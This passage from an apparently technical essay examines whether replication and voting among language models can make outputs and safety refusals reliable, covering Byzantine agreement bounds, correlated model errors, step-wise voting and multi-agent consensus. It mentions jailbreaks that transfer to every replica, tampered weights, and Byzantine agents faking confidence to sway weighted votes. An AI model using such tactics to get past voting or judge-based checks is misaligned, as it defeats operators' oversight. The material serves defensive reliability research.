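Replication can cover faults that the separate checks miss, because it compares final results, wherever the error arose. If at most $e$ machines are faulty, $e+1$ copies can detect a wrong answer, since at least one healthy machine will return a different answer. Masking the faults takes $2e+1$ copies and a trusted voter, as it does for circuits. These numbers hold even for Byzantine machines that coordinate with each other.

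More machines are necessary if no trusted component gives every machine the same input. This matters when several users change shared data and every machine has to process the changes in the same order. Suppose three machines, A, B and C, have to agree on which request comes first. B sends A a message naming request 1, but C reports to A that B named request 2. Either B sent different messages to A and C, or C misreported B's message, and A can't tell which. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that agreement in this situation takes at least $3e+1$ machines to tolerate $e$ faulty ones, so tolerating a single faulty machine takes four.

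Digital signatures expose this lie, but they don't reduce the number of machines needed if messages may arrive arbitrarily late. With $n$ machines, a healthy one can't wait for more than $n-e$ answers, because the other $e$ might never come. Up to $e$ of the answers it receives may be false, which leaves at least $n-2e$ correct ones. The correct answers are guaranteed to outnumber the false ones only if $n-2e>e$, which again requires at least $3e+1$ machines.

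All of this assumes that healthy machines give identical answers, but machines running the same language model may not. When a machine rounds after each addition, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total is 101. GPUs may split up their sums differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change the rest of the reply, so two healthy machines may send a voter different answers.

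Khosla ran 44 kinds of calculation repeatedly on a single GPU and got identical bits every time, but warns against assuming the same of other hardware. An operator could require identical GPUs, identical software, a fixed grouping of requests and, if the model picks tokens at random, a shared random seed. But identical GPUs may share a design defect, and fixing the grouping may slow the service.

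Another option is to tolerate small differences. One machine could write the reply while the others check that each token has the top score or is very close to it. Checking a finished text is faster than writing it, because a model can process all its tokens at once. The tolerance would keep rounding differences from causing a mismatch, but a Byzantine machine could still choose any of the nearly tied tokens. Two healthy machines may also disagree about whether a token is acceptable when its score is near the limit.

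As with von Neumann's circuits, replication preserves every learned flaw, so a jailbreak that works on one copy works on all of them. Any tampering that happens before the operator distributes the weights also reaches every copy.

### Voting among different models

Different models might not share each other's flaws. If three models each give a wrong answer 5% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors are common to all three. All of them are then wrong together in 1% of cases. In the other 99%, each errs independently with probability $q=0.04/0.99$, so the vote is wrong with probability

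$$0.01+0.99\,(3q^2-2q^3)\approx 1.5\%.$$

That is twice the error rate for independent models, and adding more models with the same shared errors can't bring it below 1%. Refusing a request whenever any model refuses it would not help in these cases either, because none of them does.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on human programmers. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

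Programs from different universities shared some of these mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such failures.

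*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

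Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because their members shared the same mistake.

Measurements on language models give a similar picture:

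- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
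- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote often chose a popular wrong answer.
- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by 12 models brought less than half of the improvement that independence would predict. No combination beat the best single model.

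A formula quoted in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) converts correlation into a number of effective votes. If $N$ voters have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. With the correlation of 0.77 from the forecasting study, three models count as about 1.2. Giving the same model a different problem-solving strategy for each vote sounds like an easy way to reduce the correlation, but the paper reports that it did not work.

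Pairwise correlations can still underestimate how often a whole group of models fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical estimate based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each problem, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate of shared failure could be from 3% to 8%.

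These studies measured knowledge, forecasting, mathematics and programming, but not how often different models comply with the same harmful request, which we would need to know to guarantee refusal. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimously wrong, which is some evidence that safety judgments are correlated too. Experiments also can't establish that very rare failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli argue for software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. A shared error that occurs once in a billion requests will not show up in any practical test, but it may still determine how often the vote fails.

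Using different models offers good protection against damage to any one of them, because a flipped bit in one model's weights has no effect on the others. But the models word their replies differently, so the voter can't simply compare texts. It could instead take a majority vote on whether to refuse. If the majority votes against refusing, one model still has to write the reply, and a fault in that model could make the reply harmful. The other models would then have to judge the reply, and they could make the same errors as any model used as a judge.

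### Voting at every step

Voting works better on small steps, where healthy voters usually give exactly the same answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins it. A model that gets one move in 100 wrong would almost certainly fail within the first thousand.

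Their system, MAKER, asks for each move in a separate short prompt. It collects answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

For $p=0.99$ and $k=3$, about one step in a million fails, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. For $k=4$, the chance is 98.9%, and each move takes about four answers. MAKER also discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also get the move wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

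Voting at each step corrects errors before they can spread to the next, like von Neumann's restoring organs. This requires the answers to be independent and the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. A damaged weight would break independence if all the answers came from the same machine. Where the right answer is less likely than a wrong one, voting makes things worse, because it makes the model's most likely behavior more consistent, whether or not that behavior is safe. For example, if a model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time, voting with $k=4$ lowers that to 16%.

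Refusal also doesn't break down into small steps that each have one right answer. Step-by-step voting is more promising for agents, which could put each tool call to a vote before carrying it out.

### Letting the models reach agreement themselves

Some researchers have language models exchange messages to reach agreement without a separate voter. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number. Even without a faulty agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Telling the larger model that some agents might be malicious lowered its success rate from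 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

Adding actual Byzantine agents reduced success further. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number. This failure is safe if the system can stop, but it means a single faulty agent may be able to block every decision.

Other methods give more weight to agents that seem reliable. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weight each vote by a measure of the agent's confidence and report good results with six of seven agents (85.7%) faulty. The faulty agents would win an ordinary vote, so the method depends on the confidence measure to tell good agents from bad ones. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes the assumption that faulty agents report their reliability honestly, because an adversary can fake confidence as easily as an answer. In its own method,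 each agent judges for itself the messages it receives. The paper reports that this preserved the healthy agents' abilities in cases where earlier methods collapsed.

These results come from experiments on particular kinds of faulty agents, whereas the theorem about $3e+1$ machines covers any behavior by the faulty machines. To keep that guarantee, engineers can run the agreement protocol as ordinary software and use the language models only to propose answers.
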